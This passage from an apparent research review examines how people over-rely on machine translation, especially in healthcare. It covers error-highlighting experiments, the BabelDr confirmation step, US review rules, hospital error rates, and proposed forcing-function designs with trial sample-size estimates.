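| Highlights | Planted errors highlighted | Planted errors corrected | Major errors left, Italian | Major errors left, Dutch |
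|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 44% | 19 | 24 |
| Other translators | 65% | 63% | 6 | 32 |
| Trained program | 62% | 60% | 28 | 30 |
| Model's uncertainty | 100% | 60% | 42 | 18 |

Without highlights, professionals who could read both texts missed more than half of the planted errors. They had the original beside the draft, so most of them could presumably have seen that a "not" was missing by comparing the two sentences closely, but half of the professionals left that error in. Habit or saving effort seem much more likely explanations than a lack of knowledge, though translators who don't specialise in medicine may have found some of the wrong acronyms hard to recognise.

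The study can't prove that the draft caused these misses, because nobody translated the same documents from scratch, and people who translate unaided make mistakes too. Still, it's hard to believe that half of a group of professionals would independently leave out the same "not".

Translators corrected 16 to 19 percentage points more of the planted errors when they had highlights. Much of this gain came from three wrong acronyms in one document that nobody corrected without highlights. For the other ten errors, the correction rate works out to 57% without highlights and 65% to 70% with them. Each design had only six translators, so one or two unusually careful people could have produced a difference of that size.

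Highlights based on the model's uncertainty marked every planted error in both languages, yet translators still left 40% of the errors in. The experiments with AI-written text suggested that people need to know where to look, but here that was often not enough. One reason may be that the highlights covered between 16% and 20% of the text, so serious errors were marked alongside many other passages, most of which needed no change.

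Highlights can also lead translators to miss errors that are not marked. The trained program failed to mark one of the planted errors, an added phrase. All six translators working without highlights dealt with it, but only three of the six using that program's highlights did. Groups of six are too small to rule out chance, but this is what one would expect if some of those using the highlights had started to check only the coloured words.

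The counts of remaining errors are less encouraging than the results for planted errors. Across both languages combined, translators with either kind of automatic highlight left about 60 major errors, compared with 43 for those without highlights. Translators given highlights based on other translators' edits left by far the fewest major errors in Italian but the most in Dutch. Each design had three translators per language, so differences between individuals probably explain much of this. The results for planted errors alone are not enough to conclude that highlights made the translations safer.

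Translators into Italian changed more than twice as much text with highlights as without them, while translators into Dutch changed about a third less. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural factors may partly explain the difference. Highlights did not consistently make translators faster. Two thirds of those who had used highlights were slower on medical texts than in their own later work without them, and two thirds were faster on social media posts.

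Most of the translators said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, although the highlights may have helped them catch more of the planted errors. One called them "more of an eye distraction", and some said they had ignored the highlights and checked every sentence instead. Even the highlights based on other professionals' edits got little praise.

The study did not require translators to respond to the highlights, for example by confirming that they had checked a highlighted word against the English. They could remove all the highlights in a passage by pressing a button. Requiring a response to each highlight might have helped them catch more of the marked errors, but it would also have interrupted them very often, since up to a fifth of the text was highlighted.

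People who aren't professionals edit machine translations too. Carpuat and colleagues describe academics who write in their own language and then correct the English translation. They also cite evidence that people who know only one of the languages can interpret and revise machine output if they have background knowledge or several possible translations to choose from. But an editor who can't check the source may smooth out a clumsy mistranslation and remove the only sign of the error.

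### Doctors who approve a sentence before the patient hears it

At Geneva University Hospitals, about one patient in ten speaks no French. The hospitals and the University of Geneva developed BabelDr, a translation tool for emergencies in which the doctor has to confirm each spoken question before the patient hears it. *A Speech-Enabled Fixed-Phrase Translator for Emergency Settings* (2019) describes how it works:

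1. The doctor asks a question aloud in French, in any wording.
2. The software recognises the words and looks for the closest match among about 25,000 standard sentences. For example, "Is your temperature high?" would become "Do you have fever?"
3. The screen shows the doctor the standard sentence in French.
4. If that is what the doctor meant to ask, the doctor clicks on it. Only then does the patient hear the translation.

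This is a forcing function in Norman's sense, since the next stage can't begin until the doctor has acted. It also suits the user's knowledge better than most of the checks described so far, because the doctor only has to judge whether two French sentences mean the same thing, not whether the Arabic is right. Human translators have already prepared the Arabic for every standard sentence, so the part the doctor can't check doesn't depend on a machine.

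Approving a back-translation looks similar on the screen but offers less protection. The doctor would still compare two French sentences, but a machine would have produced both the Arabic translation and the French back-translation. The back-translation can hide an error in the Arabic or introduce one that the Arabic doesn't contain.

In December 2017, 12 doctors used BabelDr to interview two Arabic speakers playing patients, one with a bladder infection and the other with pain from a kidney stone. All 24 interviews ended with the correct diagnosis, although four doctors also listed other possibilities for the man with the kidney stone. The typical interview took 14 minutes with one patient and 17 with the other.

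The doctors did not approve every sentence that appeared. In interviews with the woman, they spoke a median of 28.5 times and sent on a median of 19.5 sentences. With the man, the medians were 36 and 26.5. The share they sent ranged from 37% in one interview to 100% in another. Doctors who had less success with speech relied more on searching the list of sentences by keyword. A sentence chosen from the list needed no further approval, because the doctor had already read it.

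The confirmation step held back about three in ten spoken questions. Without it, patients would have heard many of these, including some questions the doctor never asked. The study doesn't report how many of the rejected sentences were wrong, or whether doctors approved any they should have rejected, so we can't tell whether the step led to appropriate reliance.

The perfect score for diagnosis is weak evidence about safety. Both conditions are among the ten most common at the hospital. The doctors knew in advance that the problem was lower back pain, and the researchers had made sure the software contained the relevant questions. The actors had a list of symptoms to confirm and gave negative or vague answers about any others. The study also had no group of doctors who used the tool without the confirmation step.

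Half of the doctors felt constrained by BabelDr, and some thought they could not ask enough questions. These limits come from translating everything in advance. A doctor can ask only about what is on the list, such as a fever, and the patient has to answer without words, for example by nodding or pointing. The tool suits predictable questions much better than it would suit a conversation about how to live with an illness.

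People still seem to have accepted BabelDr. *User Satisfaction with a Speech-Enabled Translator in Emergency Settings*, a later study by Janakiram, Gerlach and colleagues, found that more than 85% of participants were satisfied. A poster from the BabelDr team reports that it took an average of 2.7 fewer mouse clicks than MediBabble, another fixed-phrase translator. The complexity ratings in the 2021 experiment suggested that forced steps can annoy people, but BabelDr's extra click came with a way to ask a question by speaking instead of searching through a list. Satisfaction with the whole tool doesn't show what people thought of the click, or whether they would still read each sentence after a year of use.

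### A legal duty to have a translator check

In the United States, a regulation imposes a check on some machine translations in health care. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued it in *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024), under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health programmes. If an organisation covered by the law uses machine translation, a qualified human translator must review the result in any of three situations:

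- The text is critical to the rights, benefits or meaningful access of someone with limited English.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

The requirement was still in force on 20 July 2026, according to eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, a continuously updated but unofficial online version of the regulation. It doesn't cover every machine translation. HHS considered and rejected a request to require human review in all cases, according to *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services* (2026), a guide by the law firm Sheppard Mullin. The firm notes that many health-care documents will meet at least one of the three conditions anyway. The instructions for restarting epilepsy drugs in the experiment by Mehandru and colleagues would probably meet all three.

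The rule deals with missing knowledge, which a pause can't do, because a translator can read the instructions and correct them. In effect, the person who might over-rely on the translation no longer decides alone.

However, this review depends on the reviewer's attention. Like the hospital reviewer, the professionals in the study by Sarti and colleagues had fluent drafts to read, and without highlights they left more than half of the planted errors in place. A hospital translator who specialises in medicine might do better, especially with a single page of instructions instead of 64 documents, but a qualified person's review does not guarantee that a translation is safe.

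The rule also doesn't prevent anyone from skipping the review. On the scale of force that Croskerry and colleagues describe, it is only an explicit "if this, then this" rule. A nurse has to recognise that a leaflet is the kind of text that needs a review, and can still translate it on a phone and hand it over without anyone knowing. The rule would become a forcing function in the stricter sense if the hospital built it into its software, so that a discharge letter wouldn't print in Vietnamese until a translator had signed it off.

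Emergencies are an exception. According to Sheppard Mullin, HHS said in a December 2024 letter that a translator may have to check a machine translation as soon as is practicable after the emergency, and that patients should be warned that the text may contain errors. A later review can correct the record, but it can't prevent a patient from acting on a mistake in the meantime, when the patient has only the warning and usually can't read the English original.

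Some states rely more on disclosure. California requires a disclaimer on AI communications with patients if no human has reviewed them, so a provider can choose between a warning and a review. In May 2026, the state senate was considering a stricter bill, AB 1242, under which AI output without human review would not legally count as a translation. Texas requires health-care providers to disclose their use of AI.

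Federal enforcement may be changing too. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a new HHS rule under Title VI, a civil-rights law related to, but separate from, the one behind the review requirement. HHS will no longer consider disparate impact, the unequal effects of a policy that looks neutral, when deciding whether there has been discrimination. Language barriers are a common example of such effects, but the rule's consequences for translation are uncertain.

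The regulation shows what HHS expects organisations to do, which may be quite different from what their staff do. To find out whether the regulation reduces over-reliance, researchers would have to collect the machine translations that patients received, check which had been reviewed, and compare the errors in the reviewed and unreviewed translations.

### What public-service workers do without such a step

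The best evidence of everyday practice is the UK survey of 2,520 workers that Carpuat and colleagues cite, which Vieira (2024) reports in *Uses of AI Translation in UK Public Service Contexts*. It covered health and social care, legal services, the emergency services and the police, and asked specifically about translations that people used without editing.

Vieira, a researcher at the University of Bristol, recruited the workers in early 2024 through Prolific, a website for online research. They filled in a short questionnaire about whether they had ever used machine translation and for what. Those who had used it at work could go on to a longer one. After removing duplicates, unsuitable participants and people who seemed to be describing human interpreters, Vieira had 829 users, or 33% of the original sample.

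That figure may be slightly low. In the short questionnaire, 998 people, or 40%, said they had used machine translation at work. The 33% counts anyone who then dropped out as a non-user. But some of them may have misunderstood the question, as others clearly did. People who sign up for online surveys are also probably more comfortable with technology than their colleagues. A third is a reasonable estimate for this sample, but not a precise figure for the whole country, and use has probably grown since 2024.

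The workers mostly used machine translation face to face, which affects which forcing functions would work. Having a translator review the output is practical for a letter that goes out tomorrow, but not for a paramedic asking where it hurts. In conversation, a puzzled look or an answer that makes no sense can reveal some errors, but not a fluent mistranslation that changes the question and still gets a sensible answer.

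About 93% of the users spoke English as their first language. They were highly satisfied with the tools and confident that they could use them successfully, although their workplace training had rarely mentioned machine translation. Many of them used unedited translations in settings where a mistake could be serious, usually without guidance from their employer. The survey can't establish that they over-relied on the tools, because nobody checked the translations and their confidence could have been justified in most cases.

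Their satisfaction is also weak evidence that the translations were good. Senders in the study by Attanasio and colleagues also gave favourable ratings to translations they couldn't read. A police officer who translates a question into Polish and sees the other person nod may never find out what question they heard.

Vieira recommends that organisations acknowledge that their staff use machine translation, write policies for it and train people to use it. The Chartered Institute of Linguists, which published the report, also wants professional translators to oversee critical translations. Policies and training could help staff recognise when they need an interpreter, but staff would have to remember this at a busy reception desk, just as the doctors Croskerry taught had to remember to monitor their own thinking. Many of the workers used public websites on their own phones. An employer can't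 add a confirmation step to those websites, so it would first have to provide a tool that staff preferred to them.

CIOL's *AI Translation in UK Public Services* reports that Vieira followed the survey with more detailed research among 18 social workers in child protection, adult services and mental health. Interviews can show why someone trusted a translation or decided to call an interpreter. Measuring over-reliance in these jobs would also require recordings of the software's output in both languages, and a bilingual person to review them.

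## Possible forcing functions for translation and how to test them

No published experiment appears to have given two groups the same help in checking a translation but made only one group complete a forced step. Ki and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues and Sarti and colleagues each had all their own participants complete the same step (deciding, rating or editing). The designs below are therefore proposals, not yet shown to reduce over-reliance on translations.

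### Five designs for four kinds of user

In their 2021 experiment, Buçinca and colleagues used three forcing functions: people decided before seeing the AI's advice, had to ask for it, or had to wait for it. In translation, all three would delay showing the machine's version.

The other two designs make the person take part in checking the translation. In the first, software writes a question such as "How many tablets a day?" The person answers it from the text they can read, and the software compares that answer with its own answer from the text in the other language. In the second, the person has to confirm that a back-translation matches the original.

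Each cell in the table says whether the person could find an error and what they would be thinking about during the step.

| Design | Reader who doesn't know the source language | Sender who doesn't know the target language | Bilingual | Professional translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide first | Rarely. Guesses the message from the context. | No. Considers what the message must get across. | Yes. Drafts a version and compares it with the machine's. | Yes. Does the same, but loses much of the time the machine saves. |
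| On demand | No. Considers whether a translation is needed at all. | No. Considers whether to find an interpreter instead. | Sometimes. Tries to understand or write the text unaided. | Sometimes. Translates alone and asks only about hard sentences. |
| Wait | Rarely. Guesses, or thinks about something else. | No. May reread the message and fix an ambiguous phrase. | Yes, if they use the time to read the original. | Yes, if they use the time to read the original. |
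| Answer a question | Sometimes. Looks for the answer in the translation. | Sometimes. Looks for the answer in the original. | Yes. Looks for the answer in both texts. | Yes, but would probably find most questions too easy. |
| Confirm a back-translation | No. Can't read the back-translation. | Often. Compares two texts in their own language. | Yes, but could compare the original and translation directly. | Yes, but could compare the original and translation directly. |

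Deciding first suits a bilingual because it gives them their own translation to compare with the machine's. Suppose a Spanish leaflet says *Tome la pastilla sin leche* ("Take the tablet without milk"), and the machine leaves out the negative and writes "Take the tablet with milk". A bilingual who has just written "without milk" will see that one version must be wrong. If the machine's version had been on the screen from the start, they might have read the Spanish quickly and seen what they expected.

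A reader who knows no Spanish can only guess what the leaflet says before seeing the machine translation, perhaps that it is about taking a pill. A bad translation that mentions taking a pill would fit that guess, so guessing first would take time and might even make the bad translation more convincing.

Having users translate a whole document themselves first would defeat the purpose of machine translation, so a practical version would have to require less work. Before the machine's draft appears, a bilingual user could translate only the most important sentence, or note the numbers, names and negatives in the original. Professionals might benefit too, since those who worked without highlights in the study by Sarti and colleagues missed more than half of the planted errors.

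Only the question design gives readers information from the source text, but they must rely on the software to interpret that text. If the same model wrote the translation and answers the question, it may misinterpret the source in the same way both times, and the answers will match despite the error.

Questions based on the source text, unlike those based on the translation, can also cover what the translation leaves out, provided that the reader is allowed to answer "not stated in the translation". *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examined English translations of Pali texts by GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.3, and found that omissions and cut-off passages were the most common major errors. Some translations also reversed a negative.

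Xiao and colleagues also point out that, although questions and answers have helped senders decide whether to share a translation, it is unclear whether they would help readers, who need to draw the right conclusion from its content.

For senders, confirming a back-translation looks like the most practical of the five, since any translation app can produce one. But clicking "confirm" doesn't show that the sender has compared the texts. The comparison was probably easier for doctors using BabelDr, who approved only one short sentence at a time.

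### How often current systems change the meaning

The value of any forced step depends on how often the translations are wrong. Recent error rates from hospitals range from almost zero to almost 100%.

Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, tested Microsoft's Azure AI Translator on 34 sets of instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families. They split the instructions into 148 sections of about 30 to 80 words. Professional translators graded machine and human translations without knowing which was which. The table shows the share of sections with an error that could delay care, impair it or harm the patient.

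| Language | Machine translation | Professional translation |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

In one example, a warning to check the position of a nasogastric tube, which carries food through the nose to the stomach, became a warning about a "test tube". In another, "changes in sensation" after surgery became "changes in poetry".

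General-purpose language models have done better in some small tests. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to translate 100 sets of instructions into Spanish. Doctors and medical interpreters questioned only one translation, over the word for "concussion", and then decided it was acceptable. Even with no unacceptable translations in 100, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

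In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) tested three tools on four sets of instructions, each translated into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. Professional translators found potentially harmful errors in the translations from Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate but none in those from ChatGPT-4. Each tool produced only 12 translations, too few to establish that ChatGPT-4 is safe.

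*Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, a larger comparison by Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, found that ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate both got at least 90% of sentences right in Spanish and Chinese. Both did less well in Russian, where the review *Beyond translation* puts accuracy at about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and 80% for Google Translate, with potentially harmful errors in up to 6% of the sets of instructions.

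These hospital studies all tested systems much weaker than today's best. The rates are probably lower with newer models, but the studies can't show by how much, or whether Somali translations are now as accurate as Spanish ones.

The error rates also depend on who evaluates the translations. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin et al., 2026) re-examined Russian translations from a 2024 competition. The competition's evaluators spent a median of 34 seconds on each passage and found an average of 0.22 major errors in it. Professional translators with no time limit spent more than six minutes per passage and found 1.74, about eight times as many.

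Major errors in that study included ones that made the text hard to read, so not all of them changed the meaning. Human translation also scored poorly under the strict count, slightly worse than the best two systems when errors were weighted by severity. A claim that a system makes serious errors 2% of the time therefore means little unless the reader knows who checked the translations, how long they took and what they counted as serious.

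### What forcing would cost at a 2% error rate

Still, 2% is a reasonable illustration for a language that machines translate well, and it matches the 2019 figure for harmful errors in discharge instructions that Google Translate put into Spanish. But it would be of little use to an Armenian speaker, since *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* reports only 55% accuracy for Armenian.

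Suppose people use 1,000 translations, 20 of which are bad. The net-effect formula needs values for the gain on bad translations and the loss on good ones. No translation experiment provides them, so the calculation borrows the estimates from the 2021 experiment, 0.19 and 0.05:

- extra bad translations rejected: 20 × 0.19 = 3.8
- extra good translations rejected: 980 × 0.05 = 49

If both mistakes are equally harmful, the forced step does far more harm than good. It is worthwhile only if accepting a bad translation is at least about 13 times (49 / 3.8) as harmful as rejecting a good one. That could easily be true for instructions on restarting epilepsy drugs, but it is unlikely for a restaurant menu.

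The ratio falls to about 3.5 at the 7% rate Martos and colleagues found for Spanish. Above the break-even rate of about 21%, a forced step is worthwhile even if both mistakes are equally harmful. But at 92%, the rate for Somali, the hospital should stop using the tool for that language rather than ask staff to think carefully about each translation.

These ratios depend heavily on the borrowed values. The estimated loss of 0.05 is uncertain. If it were 0.02, the ratio at a 2% error rate would be about 5 instead of 13. The estimated gain could be even further off, because participants in the 2021 experiment could see the food that the AI had missed. For a sender who can't read the translation and has no checking aid, the gain may be zero.

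Making people wait 30 seconds for each of 1,000 translations would also take more than eight hours, or over two hours for each extra bad translation they reject.

### When the step should appear

Buçinca and colleagues left how much forcing to use, and when, to later research. Translation software could impose a forcing step every time, only for risky content, or only when quality estimation flags a sentence as doubtful.

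A flag is meant to concentrate interruptions on the translations that contain errors. The table applies the same borrowed values to 1,000 translations, 20 of which are bad. The flags are hypothetical, and each marks 100 translations.

| When the step appears | Bad translations interrupted | Extra bad ones rejected | Extra good ones rejected | How many times costlier a bad acceptance must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
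| Always | 20 of 20 | 3.8 | 49 | 13 |
| When a good flag marks the text | 16 of 20 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| When a weak flag marks the text | 10 of 20 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 2.4 |

Even the weak flag makes forcing much easier to justify. The good flag would cut the waiting from over eight hours to 50 minutes, and people would still reject about four fifths as many extra bad translations as they would if the step always appeared.

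A flag as good as the one in the second row may be realistic. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* describes a panel of language models that rated Pali translations for risk. Reviewing the riskiest 10% caught 81.6% of the major errors. Other models had labelled most of those errors with the help of a human translation, but the ratings also did better than the alternatives when tested against 500 labels by the paper's author.

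The models on the panel were stronger than the translation models. A panel of models from the same class as the translation models did clearly worse. An app that already translates with the best model available has no stronger model to check its translations.

Finding the exact words that are wrong is harder than ranking whole passages. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) cites a 2025 competition in which the best automatic detectors scored only 9% to 13% at this, compared with 47% for people. The score, F1, rises when a detector marks characters that are wrong and falls when it marks correct ones.

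Their own tests are more encouraging about major errors. On one set of translations, people agreed with one another on the location of major errors with an F1 of 45%, and two of the four models tested agreed with people almost as well (43%). The models were much worse than people at finding minor errors, but that matters less for a forced step, since a nurse doesn't need to be interrupted for a misplaced comma. Still, 45% is low even for people, so designers of software that interrupts someone should be cautious about having it mark which words to check.

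The developer also has to choose how doubtful a translation must be before the step appears. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) describes a system built for a competition that included detecting error-free passages. It shows that two systems can separate good translations from bad about equally well but differ in how much their results suffer when the threshold is slightly off. Garland and Berger chose a system that was less sensitive to such errors, because a threshold that suited last year's texts might not suit this year's. A translation app that moves from hotel bookings to medical letters would face the same problem.

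No threshold catches every bad translation, and people may treat an unflagged translation as approved. The good flag misses four of the 20 bad translations. Suppose people used to reject half of all bad translations on their own but now check only the flagged ones. They would accept two bad translations that they would previously have caught, which cancels about two thirds of the three extra catches they gained from the flag. With the weak flag, they would catch about two more but miss five they would previously have caught, so more bad translations would get through than with no forced step.

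Some translators in the study by Sarti and colleagues may have relied on the highlights in this way. A trial of a flagged step should therefore also measure what people do with unflagged translations.

A forcing function can also be triggered by a text's content, which doesn't require the software to detect the error. The American rule on health-care translation does this by requiring human review when accuracy is essential. Interrupting people only over doses, legal deadlines or allergies directs their checks to texts where accepting a bad translation could easily do 13 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, although errors are no more common in those texts.

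Such texts are hard to recognise. A program can look for numbers, drug names and negatives, but "changes in sensation" contains none of these. A phone app also can't easily tell whether "take two" refers to tablets or biscuits. It would make sense to interrupt people when either the content looks risky or the estimated translation quality is doubtful, because one trigger may catch cases the other misses.

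The wording of the interruption also matters. Savoldi and colleagues cite evidence that people without special training find numerical quality scores hard to interpret. A sender would know what to check after a warning that the translation "may have the wrong dose", but not after a score such as "quality: 71%". Savoldi and colleagues also stress that a warning is not enough, because people need to know how to recover from the error. The interruption should therefore offer options such as rewording the message or sending it to a translator.

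### A trial with four groups

To find out whether a forced step adds anything to a checking aid, researchers could assign people at random to four groups. The simplest version would build on the experiment by Ki and colleagues, with English speakers deciding whether to send translations they can't read:

| | No checking aid | Checking aid |
|---|---|---|
| No forced step | See the translation and decide once | See the translation and the aid together, and decide once |
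| Forced step | Decide, then look again and decide again | Decide, then see the aid and decide again |

Ki and colleagues have run both groups in the bottom row, but not those in the top row. The most useful comparison is between the two groups with an aid, because it would show whether a developer who already offers a back-translation or a question table should also make people decide before seeing it.

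The three explanations for over-reliance predict different results. If senders lack the knowledge to judge a translation, the forced step should have no effect without an aid, and the aid should help whether or not they decide first. If they have the knowledge but accept translations out of habit, the step should help even without an aid. If checking takes too much effort, most of the improvement should come from the aid, because it makes checking easier. Deciding first could also do harm by making people defend their first answer against what the aid shows them.

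Repeating the trial with bilinguals would be a good test of these explanations, since they are the people for whom the step alone should work. Readers would need a different aid from senders.

The main outcomes should be how many bad translations people accept and, separately, how many good ones they reject. The researchers should also record the time spent on each translation, including any enforced wait.

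Abandonment is harder to measure, because people in a paid experiment usually finish it. The researchers could let participants switch to an ordinary translator at any point and count how many do. They should keep those people in the results for their original group. Otherwise, a step that drove away impatient people would look more effective than it was, because the results would include only the patient people who stayed.

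Someone also has to establish which translations are bad. Ki and colleagues' five bilingual judges agreed only moderately (0.449 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the researchers chose 20 of the 40 translations partly because the judges agreed on them. That makes the scoring more reliable but leaves out borderline translations, where people may most need help. Popov and colleagues' findings suggest using professional translators and giving them plenty of time.

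### How many people the trial would need

Suppose people accept 40% of bad translations without the forced step, and the researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 30%. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of judgements needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.70) / (0.40 − 0.30)² ≈ 353

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 to 80% power. With that power, the trial would detect a fall of this size four times out of five.

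The formula is valid only if all 353 judgements are independent. If one person judges ten bad translations, those ten judgements tend to be alike, because some people are more trusting than others. Researchers correct for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgements per person and ρ is how strongly one person's judgements resemble each other.

If each person makes ten judgements and ρ is 0.1, which is only a guess, the multiplier is 1.9. Each group then needs about 671 judgements of bad translations, or 68 people. If ρ is 0.2, each group needs 99 people. Ki and colleagues had 18 people per aid, each judging ten bad translations. If ρ is 0.1, those 180 judgements per group are equivalent to only about 95 independent ones.

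These numbers are enough to compare two groups. Showing that the step works better with an aid than without one takes more people, because it requires comparing two differences, each with its own uncertainty. If people accept 40% of bad translations in three of the groups and 30% in the group with both the step and the aid, each group needs about 730 independent judgements. With the same multiplier of 1.9, that comes to 139 people per group, or 556 altogether.

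An increase in the share of good translations that people reject may be even harder to detect. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% requires about 1,091 independent judgements per group, three times as many as detecting the fall from 40% to 30%. A trial designed only around bad translations could therefore find the benefit of a forced step and miss this harm. The harm would matter more at a 2% error rate, because 49 out of every 50 translations are good.

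The texts need to vary as well. If everyone judges the same 20 translations, the result may depend on a few unusual sentences, however many people take part. Drawing each person's translations at random from a pool of several hundred would reduce that risk.

A short trial would probably have to make half of the translations bad, as Ki and colleagues did, and people who keep finding errors may become more careful than in ordinary use. At a realistic rate of 2%, a person has to use 500 translations to see ten bad ones, which would take ten weeks at ten messages every working day. That is also long enough to see whether people start clicking through the step without thinking.

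A hospital couldn't let planted errors reach patients, so it would have to run the long trial on simulated messages or have a bilingual reviewer stop the bad translations before delivery. It should also compare the beginning of the trial with the end. Each person would see only about five bad translations in the last five weeks, so detecting the same fall from 40% to 30% in that period alone would take about 99 people per group instead of 68, plus extra to cover dropouts.
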